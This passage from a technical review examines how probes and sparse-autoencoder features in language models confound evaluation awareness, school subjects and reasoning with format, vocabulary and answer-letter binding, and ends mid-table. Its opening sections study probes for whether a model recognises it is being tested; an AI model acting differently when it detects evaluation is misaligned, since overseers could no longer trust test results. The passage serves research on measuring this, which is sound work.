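The standard probe was trained on the benchmark questions and the original user requests, so its success on them is weak evidence that it detects evaluation. Its results on the other two cells show that it relied on format. Under the crossed design, these percentages give a format difference of about 97 points and an evaluation difference of about 2 for the standard probe, compared with about 3 and 96 for the paired probe. The results were similar at the other layers.

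When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user requests in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so formal language was not the cause. Another check found that some of the rewritten questions contained an answer that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the rewritten requests as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards. The added answers had hidden much of the format effect, so anyone who turns exam questions into prose should check for similar additions.

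The standard probe may not have been wrong about the rewritten requests. A request with four lettered options differs from an exam question only in its origin, and the prompt doesn't show that a user first asked it in another form. School subjects avoid this difficulty because a question about lipids is still about biology when it is rewritten as prose.

### Does paired training solve the problem?

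The paired probe may have succeeded by detecting the typical topics and tasks of ShareGPT, since all the ordinary-use prompts come from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts do. Such a probe would classify all four cells correctly without any information about whether the model was being tested.

The dialogue lines make this explanation more plausible. Devbunova used only the first turn of each MuTual dialogue and describes it as an approximation of the original task. Without the question that followed it in the benchmark, an opening remark gives little indication that anyone is testing the model. Yet the paired probe classified all these lines as evaluation. Their shorter length or resemblance to scripted conversation could explain this.

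The test set can't rule out such shortcuts, because it comes from the same four pools of prompts as the training set. Devbunova also made the rewritten questions from the user requests in the other cell, so a random split can put a request in the training set and its rewritten version in the test set unless the researcher keeps the two together.

Probes in other fields have failed when the source changed. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 37.9% drop in performance when probes for language proficiency were tested on a new collection of learners' texts. The paper attributes the drop to the probes, which tended to rely on the language and topic of the texts. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) addresses a similar weakness in deception probes by training on one dataset and testing on three others.

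Devbunova tested both probes on 920 prompts from two new sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which are benchmarks of harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of the prompts as evaluation. This fits the view that the paired probe had learned to recognise particular datasets. But harmful requests are often worded as a real user might word them, so "ordinary use" is a reasonable classification from the text alone.

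A more demanding test would hold out whole datasets from training in both classes. For example, researchers might train the probe on MMLU questions about biology and mathematics, in multiple-choice and prose form, then have it classify textbook exercises and encyclopaedia articles on the same subjects. Each new source would have to cover both subjects.

Another approach is to match prompts in pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts, each giving the same task in an evaluation-style framing and an ordinary one. The two versions have similar style, length and topic, and the test prompts come from four separate datasets. Researchers cannot match prompts on different subjects this closely, because changing the subject changes the task. They could still use the same sentence structure for both subjects, for example by asking for "the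 process that plants use to make sugar" and "the operation that undoes multiplication".

### The follow-up on 37 models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused Devbunova's prompts in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a study of 37 open models. The models classified ordinary transcripts as evaluation or deployment, then did the same for the crossed prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Devbunova's experiment, the AUC fell from 0.644 on the ordinary transcripts to 0.491 on the crossed prompts, slightly below chance. It classified over 90% of the benchmark questions correctly but hardly any of the rewritten user requests. The highest AUC on the crossed prompts was 0.622, from the small Gemma-3-1B-Instruct.

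These scores describe the models' answers. To examine the hidden states, Nayan and colleagues used separate pairs of prompts to build probes for ten Gemma models, then tested the probes on the crossed set. The best layer in each model reached an AUC of 0.63 to 0.75, but the average over layers was 0.46 to 0.60. Selecting the best of 25 to 47 layers after seeing the scores inflates the higher range.

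Devbunova's paired probe did far better than the Gemma probes on prompts from the same four cells. The gap would make sense if Devbunova's probe had learned to recognise the sources, since the Gemma probes never trained on them. But the studies used different models and probe-building methods, so the gap could have other causes.

Nayan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that models have a representation of evaluation that does not depend on format. Their main evidence is a probe trained on part of a set of 400 questions about whether a model is being tested. On held-out questions, the probe kept an AUC of at least 0.98 after the researchers rewrote the questions in ways that disrupted the models' answers. But the published rewrites add the same text to prompts in both classes and leave the original wording intact, so a probe that relied on the original differences in wording and layout would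 also have scored well.

The study also reports the average activation of individual sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, including these three. It gives values for each cell and for user requests rewritten in a formal tone.

| Prompts | Feature 134 | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 34.9 | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 33.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
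| Dialogue lines | 49.3 | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| User requests | 44.1 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| User requests in a formal tone | 37.1 | 46.6 | 1.1 |

Feature 134 mainly follows format. It differs by about 13 between the benchmark format and free-form text, but by only about 3 between evaluation and ordinary use.

Feature 547 is easier to mistake for an evaluation feature. Among free-form prompts, it is much higher on the dialogue lines than on the user requests, but rewriting the requests in a formal tone raises it from 13.8 to 46.6, slightly above its value on the dialogue lines. Style alone can therefore produce a difference as large as the apparent evaluation effect. The four cells of the original design would not have revealed this.

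Feature 15800 shows an interaction between format and source. It is high on genuine benchmark questions and close to zero everywhere else, so neither the benchmark format nor a benchmark source alone activates it. The tokens most closely associated with it include words for "statement" in three languages, and Nayan and colleagues suggest that it responds to how benchmarks present assertions. A dimension that was high on biology exams but low on biology prose and mathematics exams would raise the same question of whether it responds to the subject or to a habit of the people who write biology exams.

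### Varying four surface factors at once

"Format" covers many separate features, and a comparison of exams with prose changes most of them together. A factorial design shows which ones matter. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, used one with 14 simple questions from arithmetic, logic, factual recall and linguistics. Each question came in 16 versions, covering every combination of two options for each of four factors:

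- the wording of the question
- the wording of the restriction on possible answers
- the presence of irrelevant text at the start
- the instructions for the output

This gives 14 × 16 = 224 prompts. For each factor, 112 prompts have the first option and 112 have the second, with the questions and the other three factors balanced between them, so the same prompts can be used to measure all four effects and their interactions. Answer type is not one of the crossed factors, since 11 questions have yes-or-no or true-or-false answers and three have lettered options.

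Guda recorded the final token's hidden state in 18 models, removed the direction tied to the predicted next token, and looked for the directions in which the remainder varied most across prompts. The preprint describes the leading directions as tracking surface form and the next group as tracking which question the prompt asks. The measurements only partly support this division. Near the end of the network, versions of the same question were generally more alike along the leading directions than along the next group, so the leading directions also carry information about the question.

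In a forum post about the work, Guda reports that changing the surface factors barely affected how widely the variance was spread over directions, while using more distinct questions, with the total number of prompts fixed, spread it over many more. This is weak evidence that format matters little, because the comparison is uneven. If the effects of surface factors add up, four factors with two options each can contribute at most four directions, while every new question can contribute another. A surface factor could also shift a single dimension a long way without changing the overall spread.

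*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports an almost opposite result, using a different measure. The researchers combined prompt templates with questions and estimated how much of the variance in the model's next-token score came from each. The template accounted for more of the variance than the question in every model they tested except two small versions of GPT-2. The models were fairly old, and the study measured output scores rather than hidden states. Even so, the contrast with Guda's result is a reason to measure the effect of format separately for each candidate dimension rather than rely on a general estimate.

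### One wording per format is not enough

Even a fully crossed experiment can mislead if each format has only one wording. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested this for evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six ways to present a prompt as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. Every pair contained the same task text. For each pair, Noël took the difference between the average hidden states under the two framings to get a direction that should represent evaluation.

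Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Directions from different pairs of framings had a similarity of only 0.37. Adding more tasks therefore makes the direction more precise but no less dependent on the wording. Similarly, a researcher who tested 5,000 biology questions with a single header could get a very stable result that holds only for that header.

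Changing the wording even reversed a conclusion about model size. Noël scored how well the directions separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one pair of framings and −0.82 after Noël changed only the ordinary-use framing. Across the whole design, differences between the models explained 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and most of the rest came from interactions between models and prompts.

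Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine pairs of framings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. Noël measured smaller differences among the Qwen models, and with the same set of tasks, no number of framings would have been enough to rank them reliably. These estimates don't carry over directly to subject dimensions. A pilot study with several headers and prose styles would show how much the subject difference changes with the wording, and so how many versions the main experiment needs.

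The way researchers process the data can affect the scores as much as the prompts do. Noël compared 12 ways of processing the same data, all consistent with one published description. They differed in choices such as which layers to include, whether to drop the opening marker and white space before averaging, and how to encode line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single component. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the method before they see the results or by reporting results under several methods.

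## How can subject content be told apart from subject vocabulary and notation?

A dimension can pass a crossed design, which tests every subject in every format, and still respond only to words or notation. Matching the format doesn't remove these differences, because "ATP" and "enzyme" appear in both biology exams and biology prose, and digits appear in mathematics whatever the layout.

Vocabulary can mislead detectors of harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill a Python process". *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes false alarms on conversations about Plague Inc., a game in which players spread a virus. A biology dimension could likewise respond to biology vocabulary rather than biology content.

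### Choosing candidate features

The most thorough test of this problem concerns reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined sparse autoencoder features that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. These solutions often contain words such as "wait" and "let's", so a feature could separate the two kinds of text by responding to those words. They therefore counted a feature as a reasoning feature only if its activity stayed low on other text containing such words and it remained active when the reasoning was reworded.

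They compared 1,000 texts containing reasoning with 1,000 ordinary web texts, in pieces of 64 tokens. For each text, they recorded a feature's highest value on any token. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature averages 14 on reasoning text and 10 on other text, with a standard deviation of 5, its Cohen's d is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

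Ma and colleagues kept the 100 features with the highest d, usually out of 16,384. In the main experiments, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04. Even the best candidates detected reasoning only modestly well. In one model, the 100 features that best separated the texts had an average AUC of 0.67.

### Inserting a few words

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it had the highest average value. They inserted three of these tokens into ordinary web texts, at the start, scattered through the text or in place of other words. They also tried short phrases, for a total of eight methods, and kept the largest shift. They called a feature token-driven if the insertion raised its value by a d of at least 0.8, partially token-driven if d was between 0.5 and 0.8, and weakly token-driven if it was between 0.2 and 0.5.

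Across 22 combinations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method, the researchers report that 45% to 90% of the candidates responded to insertion alone. A few of the additional runs fall outside that range, as low as 43% and as high as 96%. The table gives each model's percentages with candidates ranked by Cohen's d.

| Model | Large response (d ≥ 0.8) | Any response (d ≥ 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
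| Gemma-3-12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

The headline range includes many small shifts. In Gemma-2-2B, the model used for most of the evidence on subject dimensions, inserted words had a large effect on only 1–2% of candidates, which is a reason not to assume that every feature in this model is a word detector.

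Inserted words also don't always account for a feature's full activity. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, inserting words raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 on reasoning text.

Ma and colleagues compared the altered texts only with untouched ones, so part of the shift could come from inserting anything at all. In the same layer of Gemma-3-12B, putting the tokens at the very start worked best for 70% of the features, and hidden states near the start of a text are often unusual anyway. A second control, with equally rare but unrelated words inserted at the same positions, would strengthen the experiment by isolating the effect of the chosen words.

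### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Some candidates barely responded to inserted words. For these, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, look for failures. It received a feature's top tokens and several texts that activated it strongly, and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote two kinds of test:

- text without reasoning that fits the pattern, which counted as a false alarm if the feature exceeded half of its highest value on the reasoning samples
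- a paraphrase of real reasoning in different words, which counted as a miss if the feature stayed below 5% of that value

Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early after finding three false alarms and three misses.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B was highly active on a solution that divided four bananas between two friends. It was also active on furniture assembly instructions that included "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece". It was nearly inactive on a paraphrase of the banana problem that kept the arithmetic but dropped the first-person planning: "With 4 bananas and 2 buddies, division is the necessary operation". Gemini classified the feature as detecting phrases such as "I need to" and "I should".

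None of the 248 features tested this way in the main experiments, or the 126 in the additional runs, qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. This is strong evidence that the features are unreliable, but not that they usually fail. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind, so a feature could respond correctly to 47 of them and still produce three failures. Gemini also made the final classification, and some of its counterexamples are debatable, since working out which board goes at the bottom arguably requires reasoning. For a subject dimension, error rates on a fixed set of texts would be more informative than a verdict based on a search for failures.

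Some features stay active when a text is reworded. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) tested its features for personality traits again after a language model had paraphrased all 500 pairs of texts for each trait. The feature for conscientiousness was active on 349 texts that expressed the trait and 20 that did not. This test was less demanding than one in which the paraphrases are written to defeat a particular feature.

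### Why sparsity might favour a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a sparse autoencoder might pick up a word like "wait" more easily than the reasoning around it. They model the hidden state on reasoning text as a sum of two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The first part is a cue of strength a, which always lies along direction v₁. The second part is content of strength b, which varies from one piece of reasoning to another. This content is spread randomly over k − 1 other directions, so its typical size along each is b/√(k − 1).

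The autoencoder has to represent h with a list of values z, one per direction. It minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values in z. If the directions are perpendicular, the best solution moves every value towards zero by λ/2 and sets any value smaller than λ/2 to exactly zero. A strong cue therefore survives with size a − λ/2, while content that is spread thinly mostly disappears. The theorem limits how much of the content's energy, meaning the sum of its squared values, survives on average:

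surviving energy ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. If the content is spread over 4 directions, its typical value along each is 0.5, and about half of its energy survives. If it is spread over 100 directions, the typical value is 0.1 and u is 2. The formula then gives an upper bound of 5% on the surviving energy, and the exact figure is about 1%.

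The argument assumes that the autoencoder already has the right directions, that these are perpendicular, and that the content varies equally along all of them. The last assumption matters most for school subjects. If all biology text shared one direction regardless of its wording, a sparse autoencoder could represent that direction as easily as a cue. The theorem can't show whether such a direction exists, and it doesn't apply directly to dimensions 2106 and 1046, the supposed biology and mathematics dimensions, because Roh and colleagues read those straight from the hidden state without a sparse code.

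Other training methods suggest that some signals persist across wordings. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders in which a fifth of the features had to stay similar from one token to the next. On MMLU questions, these features grouped tokens by subject more clearly than those of ordinary sparse autoencoders, which mostly grouped tokens by part of speech. The subjects also differ in vocabulary, so the persistent signal could still come from a few technical words earlier in the question.

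In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the average hidden state of passages of 32 to 512 tokens and tested them on five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (revising a plan after meeting an obstacle). To control for vocabulary, they had a language model rewrite each test passage twice, once keeping the reasoning without its usual words and once keeping the words without the reasoning. The best passage-level feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages without the usual words, while the token-level features detected under 5%. The comparison somewhat favours the passage-level features, because the rewrites removed words that had activated the token-level ones. Still, it suggests that the failures Ma and colleagues found may come partly from training autoencoders on one token at a time.

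### Proposed tests for subjects

The same approach could test a supposed biology or mathematics dimension. The tests in this table are proposals, and which claim each one could refute depends on the result.

| Test | Example | Claim refuted by a strong response | Claim refuted by no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology terms in a recipe | "Pipe the word 'mitochondria' onto the cake" | It responds only when the topic is biology | It detects biological terms anywhere |
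| Biology in everyday words | "Why does a cut stop bleeding by itself?" | It responds only to technical terms | It tracks the topic of biology |
| Dates and prices | "The 14:35 train on 12 March costs £27.50" | It responds only to mathematics | It detects digits anywhere |
| Mathematics without digits | "Is the sum of two odd numbers always even?" | It responds only to digits and symbols | It tracks the topic of mathematics |
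| A word in its other sense | "The equation has two roots" | It responds only to the biological meaning | It detects the word in any sense |

A "strong response" needs a definition before the test begins. One option is a d of at least 0.8 relative to matched control texts, with enough texts to distinguish a weaker response from noise. A result between the two extremes would refute neither claim. A dimension that responded to both the recipe and the everyday question would probably mix vocabulary with topic. Ma and colleagues leave open the same possibility for their features.

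The recipe should include biological terms without becoming a text about biology. A biological word written in icing works better than "yeast" or "enzyme", because yeast and enzymes are part of the explanation of how bread rises. The control is the same recipe with the biological word replaced by an equally rare word from another field, such as "stalactite".

The result depends on how researchers summarise a dimension's values across tokens. If a dimension is at 40 on "mitochondria" and 0 on the other 99 tokens, its maximum is 40 but its average is 0.4. Ma and colleagues used the maximum, which would show a strong response, but the importance score uses an average and would hardly change. It would be best to report the value on the inserted word separately from the values on the words after it. If the values on "icing" and "oven" also rise, the dimension responds to more than the inserted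 word itself.

Rewriting a question in everyday words still leaves clues to its subject, such as "cut" and "bleeding". In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem by comparing probes on models' hidden states with classifiers that had only the text. Both predicted what a request requires, such as whether the model has to look something up. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes on four models were 20 to 24 percentage points more accurate than the best text-based classifier, so the hidden states evidently contained more than the vocabulary.

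For biology, researchers could train a word-count classifier on exam questions and keep only the everyday biology questions that it fails to recognise as biology. They should also ask the language model which subject each question belongs to, because a low value on a question that the model doesn't identify as biology would be weak evidence about the dimension.

**Numbers.** *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) points out that the same digits, such as 911, can be a quantity or a string of characters. Telephone numbers would therefore be useful to add to dates and prices. A dimension that responds to prices but not to telephone numbers would detect quantities rather than digits.

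Mathematics prompts without digits also need two versions, one with numbers written as words and one with no specific numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), most text embedding models were slightly more accurate with "twenty-four" than with "24". If language models are similar, spelling out the numbers removes the notation, but the model can still use the quantities. Dimension 1046 is negative on most of a prompt, so the measure should be its distance from its usual value, in either direction.

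Words with two senses can help tell subject content from vocabulary. Good candidates are "roots" and "cell", which Roh and colleagues list among the tokens with the highest values in dimension 2106. The context that shows which sense is meant has to come before the word, as in "The equation has two roots" rather than "the roots of the equation", because a hidden state can't reflect later text.

The result also depends on which layer is tested. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of sentences in which a word such as "space" had the same meaning or different meanings. In GPT-2 small, autoencoder features generally distinguished the meanings better in deeper layers. Averaging over all layers could therefore make a dimension look as if it only detects a word, even if it separates the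 word's meanings in deeper layers.

### Separate controls for words and sentence form

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove selected knowledge from a model, already controls separately for words and form. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. One set of control questions shared words with questions about the disaster but covered another topic, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep in the ocean. Another set used the same sentence pattern as the disaster questions, asking, for example, how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished a race.

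One unlearning method, used with an older set of training data, reduced accuracy from 70% to 42% on the questions with shared words and from 36% to 6% on those with a shared pattern. A single combined score would not have shown that both kinds of resemblance caused damage. Peleg and colleagues also arranged other questions in 16 steps of increasing distance from the topic. A biology test could similarly move from biochemistry to chemistry, physics and law to show how far from biology dimension 2106 still responds.

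### Is vocabulary part of the subject?

These tests arguably draw too sharp a line between content and vocabulary. Biologists use words such as "phosphorylation" because their subject needs them, and a model that couldn't recognise such words would do badly on a biology exam. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) identifies keywords as an important factor in removing knowledge of hazardous biology. Ma and colleagues don't treat wording and reasoning as opposites, since people express reasoning in words.

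The objection is correct that a word detector can be a real and useful part of a model. If dimension 2106 responds to biological terms in any kind of text, that is a finding about Gemma-2-2B, and the model may use the dimension to retrieve relevant facts. But a word detector would respond to the cake example and not to the question about bleeding, so evidence of one supports a weaker claim than "this dimension tracks biology".

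The difference also matters when researchers try to change what a model knows. *BLUR* (2025) cites an experiment on a model that had been made to unlearn hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions dropped drastically when the researchers replaced one wrong answer option with a term common in the unlearned material. The subjects of the questions and the correct answers had not changed.

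## How do answer options change what a model represents?

To answer the lipids question, a model has to work out which of the four statements is false, link that statement to its letter and output the letter. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson and Wingate (2022) called the ability to link an option to its letter "symbol binding". A model with this ability should choose the same statement whatever order the options are in.

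A model can produce the right answer in words and still fail to pick its letter from a list of options. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separated the two abilities with questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model tested could produce "yellow", but some did poorly when they had to pick the letter next to "yellow" from four options. The researchers also tested copies of Olmo 7B saved during training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its accuracy at picking the letter rose from near chance to nearly 100%, though the model still did poorly on harder benchmarks. Answering in letters is therefore partly a separate skill, and damage to it would lower multiple-choice exam scores in every subject.

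### Answers that depend on the order of the options

In one example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical. They rotated the options until each one had appeared next to each letter. Phi-3-mini answered A all four times, so it was right only when A was heat.

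They tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks in this way and split the bias into two factors. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. If a model always chooses the same option on a question, the rotations spread its answers equally over A, B, C and D, so any imbalance in the totals must come from the questions that flip:

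standard deviation of the letters' shares = flip rate × positional skew

Suppose a model answers A 31% of the time and B, C and D 23% of the time each. Reordering the options might change its answer on 20% of the questions, and it might choose A in 55% of those cases. Or reordering might change its answer on 60% of the questions, with A chosen in 35% of those cases. The totals would be the same, but in the second case three times as many answers would depend on the order.

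On benchmarks with four or more options, accuracy was an average of 16.7 points higher when the right answer had the best letter than when it had the worst. The flip rate was much higher where accuracy was low (rank correlation −0.95 across models and benchmarks). If the same is true across school subjects, the order of the options will matter most in a model's weakest subjects.

Combining a model's answers across several orders of the options makes those answers more stable, but not always more correct. When Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse, the gap between letters narrowed to 8.2 points and accuracy rose by 2.8 points. But the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

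Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much newer models' accuracy on MMLU depends on the letter of the right answer. They placed every right answer next to A, then next to B, C and D in turn. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
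|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, which holds at the extremes, but Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when answering directly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced bias more consistently than increasing model size, and a model trained to reason at length before answering had almost no bias. The gaps are also relatively small in English. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

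The order of the answer options hardly affects the answers of some of the latest closed models. Ok and colleagues found that reordering the options changed 1.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, while asking again in the same order changed 1.7%. But research on subject dimensions mostly uses small open models that answer directly with a letter, which are more prone to order bias.

The position of the right answer can also vary with the subject. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that most models tend to make A the right answer when they write mathematics questions. If a researcher used such questions without shuffling the options, a dimension that responds to an upcoming answer of A could look like a mathematics dimension.

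### How a model attaches a letter to an answer

Each attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern of attention to earlier tokens. To find the heads that affect the answer letter, researchers use activation patching. They copy an internal value from one run of a model into another and check whether the answer changes.

Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the same question twice, with the right answer labeled A in one run and B in the other. They then repeated the first run but replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with the one from the second run. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the replacement had little effect before layer 24 but changed the answer from A to B from layer 24 onwards. They traced the change to a single attention head.

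When the options were labelled with unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, the model's middle layers gave higher scores to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. The scores switched to the right letters only at layer 29. This suggests that the model first represents an option's place in the list and later converts it into a letter.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found more direct evidence for these two stages. They trained probes to identify the right option from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as the models answered school science questions. The probes could do this in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in later layers at the "Answer:" cue.

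The researchers then shuffled the letters but kept the option texts in the same order. Without retraining, the probes at the line break still identified the right option's position but not its new letter. Probes near the end of the prompt identified the letter but not the position.

Wong and colleagues patched only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. This had a negligible effect at the line break but a strong effect at the final token, so the model may not use the information at the line break in the form that the probe detects. They tested only two fairly small models and one prompt layout, so the details may differ with other models or layouts.

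In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) examined an attention head in Llama-3 that strongly affects which letter the model chooses. Its outputs form four clusters, one for each option, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The head copies the identity of whichever option it attends to rather than working out the answer itself, and changing its attention can change the answer. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) suggests that similar copying heads matter for questions about images. Across different sets of option symbols, accuracy correlated at about 0.93 with how decisively these heads attended to the symbols.

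The last token's hidden state therefore contains a strong signal about the letter, which can affect any probe trained on that token. The signal has less effect on Roh and colleagues' importance score, which averages over the whole prompt.

The causal mask prevents the options from affecting the tokens before them, so measuring a dimension only on the words of the question would exclude the influence of both the options and the letter.

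### Subjects in early layers and letters in later ones

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues examined how models organise exam questions at different depths. They ran 9,181 MMLU questions through Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models and clustered the last token's hidden states at each layer. They compared the original models, given zero to five worked examples in the prompt, with versions fine-tuned on MMLU questions.

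To measure how well the clusters matched the 57 subjects, they used the adjusted Rand index (ARI). This looks at every pair of questions and counts an agreement if the two questions share both a cluster and a subject, or share neither:

ARI = (agreements − agreements expected by chance) / (all pairs − agreements expected by chance)

An ARI of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means a match no better than chance. The researchers also calculated the ARI between the clusters and the letters of the correct answers. The table gives the highest ARI values for subjects, which were in early layers, and approximate values for letters in later layers.

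| Model | Subjects, five examples | Letters, five examples | Letters, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | Below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | Below 0.05 | 0.20 |

With five examples in the prompt, 75 of the 77 clusters in an early layer of Llama-3-8B came almost entirely from one subject, and clusters for related subjects were close together. In later layers of the fine-tuned version, most questions fell into a few large clusters, and in each of these, over 90% of the questions had the same letter as their correct answer. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) for answer letters was much lower than this suggests, partly because many questions fell outside these clusters.

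The subject clusters may come largely from the examples in the prompt. Without examples, the ARI for subjects was below 0.27 in all three models. MMLU provides five example questions per subject. If Doimo and colleagues took the examples from the same subject as the question, as is usual, every five-example prompt in a subject contained the same five questions in varying order. That shared text could produce tight clusters by itself. Using examples from a different subject would show whether the clusters follow the subject of the question or that of the examples.

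Even so, an average over all layers can mix layers that group questions by subject with layers that group them by answer, at least on the last token.

### One concept in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson tested whether a model represents the same content in the same way with and without answer options. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), they studied seven relations between words: opposites, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. They wrote prompts for each relation in three formats:

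- English prompts with five worked examples, such as "resistant" and "susceptible" for opposites, followed by a new word for the model to complete
- the same kind of prompt in French or Spanish
- English multiple-choice prompts with three worked examples, where the model had to give the letter of the right word

The researchers ran 50 prompts for each of the 7 × 3 combinations, 1,050 in total, through Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. They then ranked each model's attention heads separately by their effect on the answer and by how consistently they represented the relation.

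**Effect on the answer.** The researchers used activation patching with corrupted prompts. If a normal prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", a corrupted one might pair "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small". The examples no longer show that the task is to find opposites, so the model is less likely to complete "clean" with "dirty". The researchers then replaced one head's output with its average output on normal prompts and measured the causal indirect effect (CIE):

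CIE(head) = P(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer, without replacement)

Both probabilities are for the corrupted prompt. If the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" from 5% to 25%, the CIE is 0.20. To get a head's overall score, they averaged the CIE over the prompts in each combination of relation and format, then averaged those results over the combinations.

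**Consistency.** For this ranking they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For every pair of prompts, they calculated the cosine similarity between the head's two outputs, u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

They then gave each pair a 1 if both prompts had the same relation and a 0 otherwise, whatever their formats. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

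RSA(head) = ρ(similarities, same-relation labels)

The 1,050 prompts form 550,725 pairs, and in about 14% of these pairs both prompts share a relation. A head scores well if its outputs for opposites are similar across English, French and multiple-choice prompts but differ from its outputs for plurals.

For each prompt, the researchers summed the outputs of the highest-ranked heads. They call the sum a function vector if they chose the heads by their effect, and a concept vector if they chose them by RSA. For Llama 3.1 70B, they used five heads for each vector.

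### Different heads for the answer and the concept

For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal (similarity close to 0), while the average similarity within the same type of format was 0.90. Function vectors grouped prompts mainly by format, whereas concept vectors grouped them mainly by relation. The concept vectors still contained some information about format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within the same type of format.

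The two rankings had almost no heads in common near the top.

| Model | Shared heads in the top 5 | In the top 20 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
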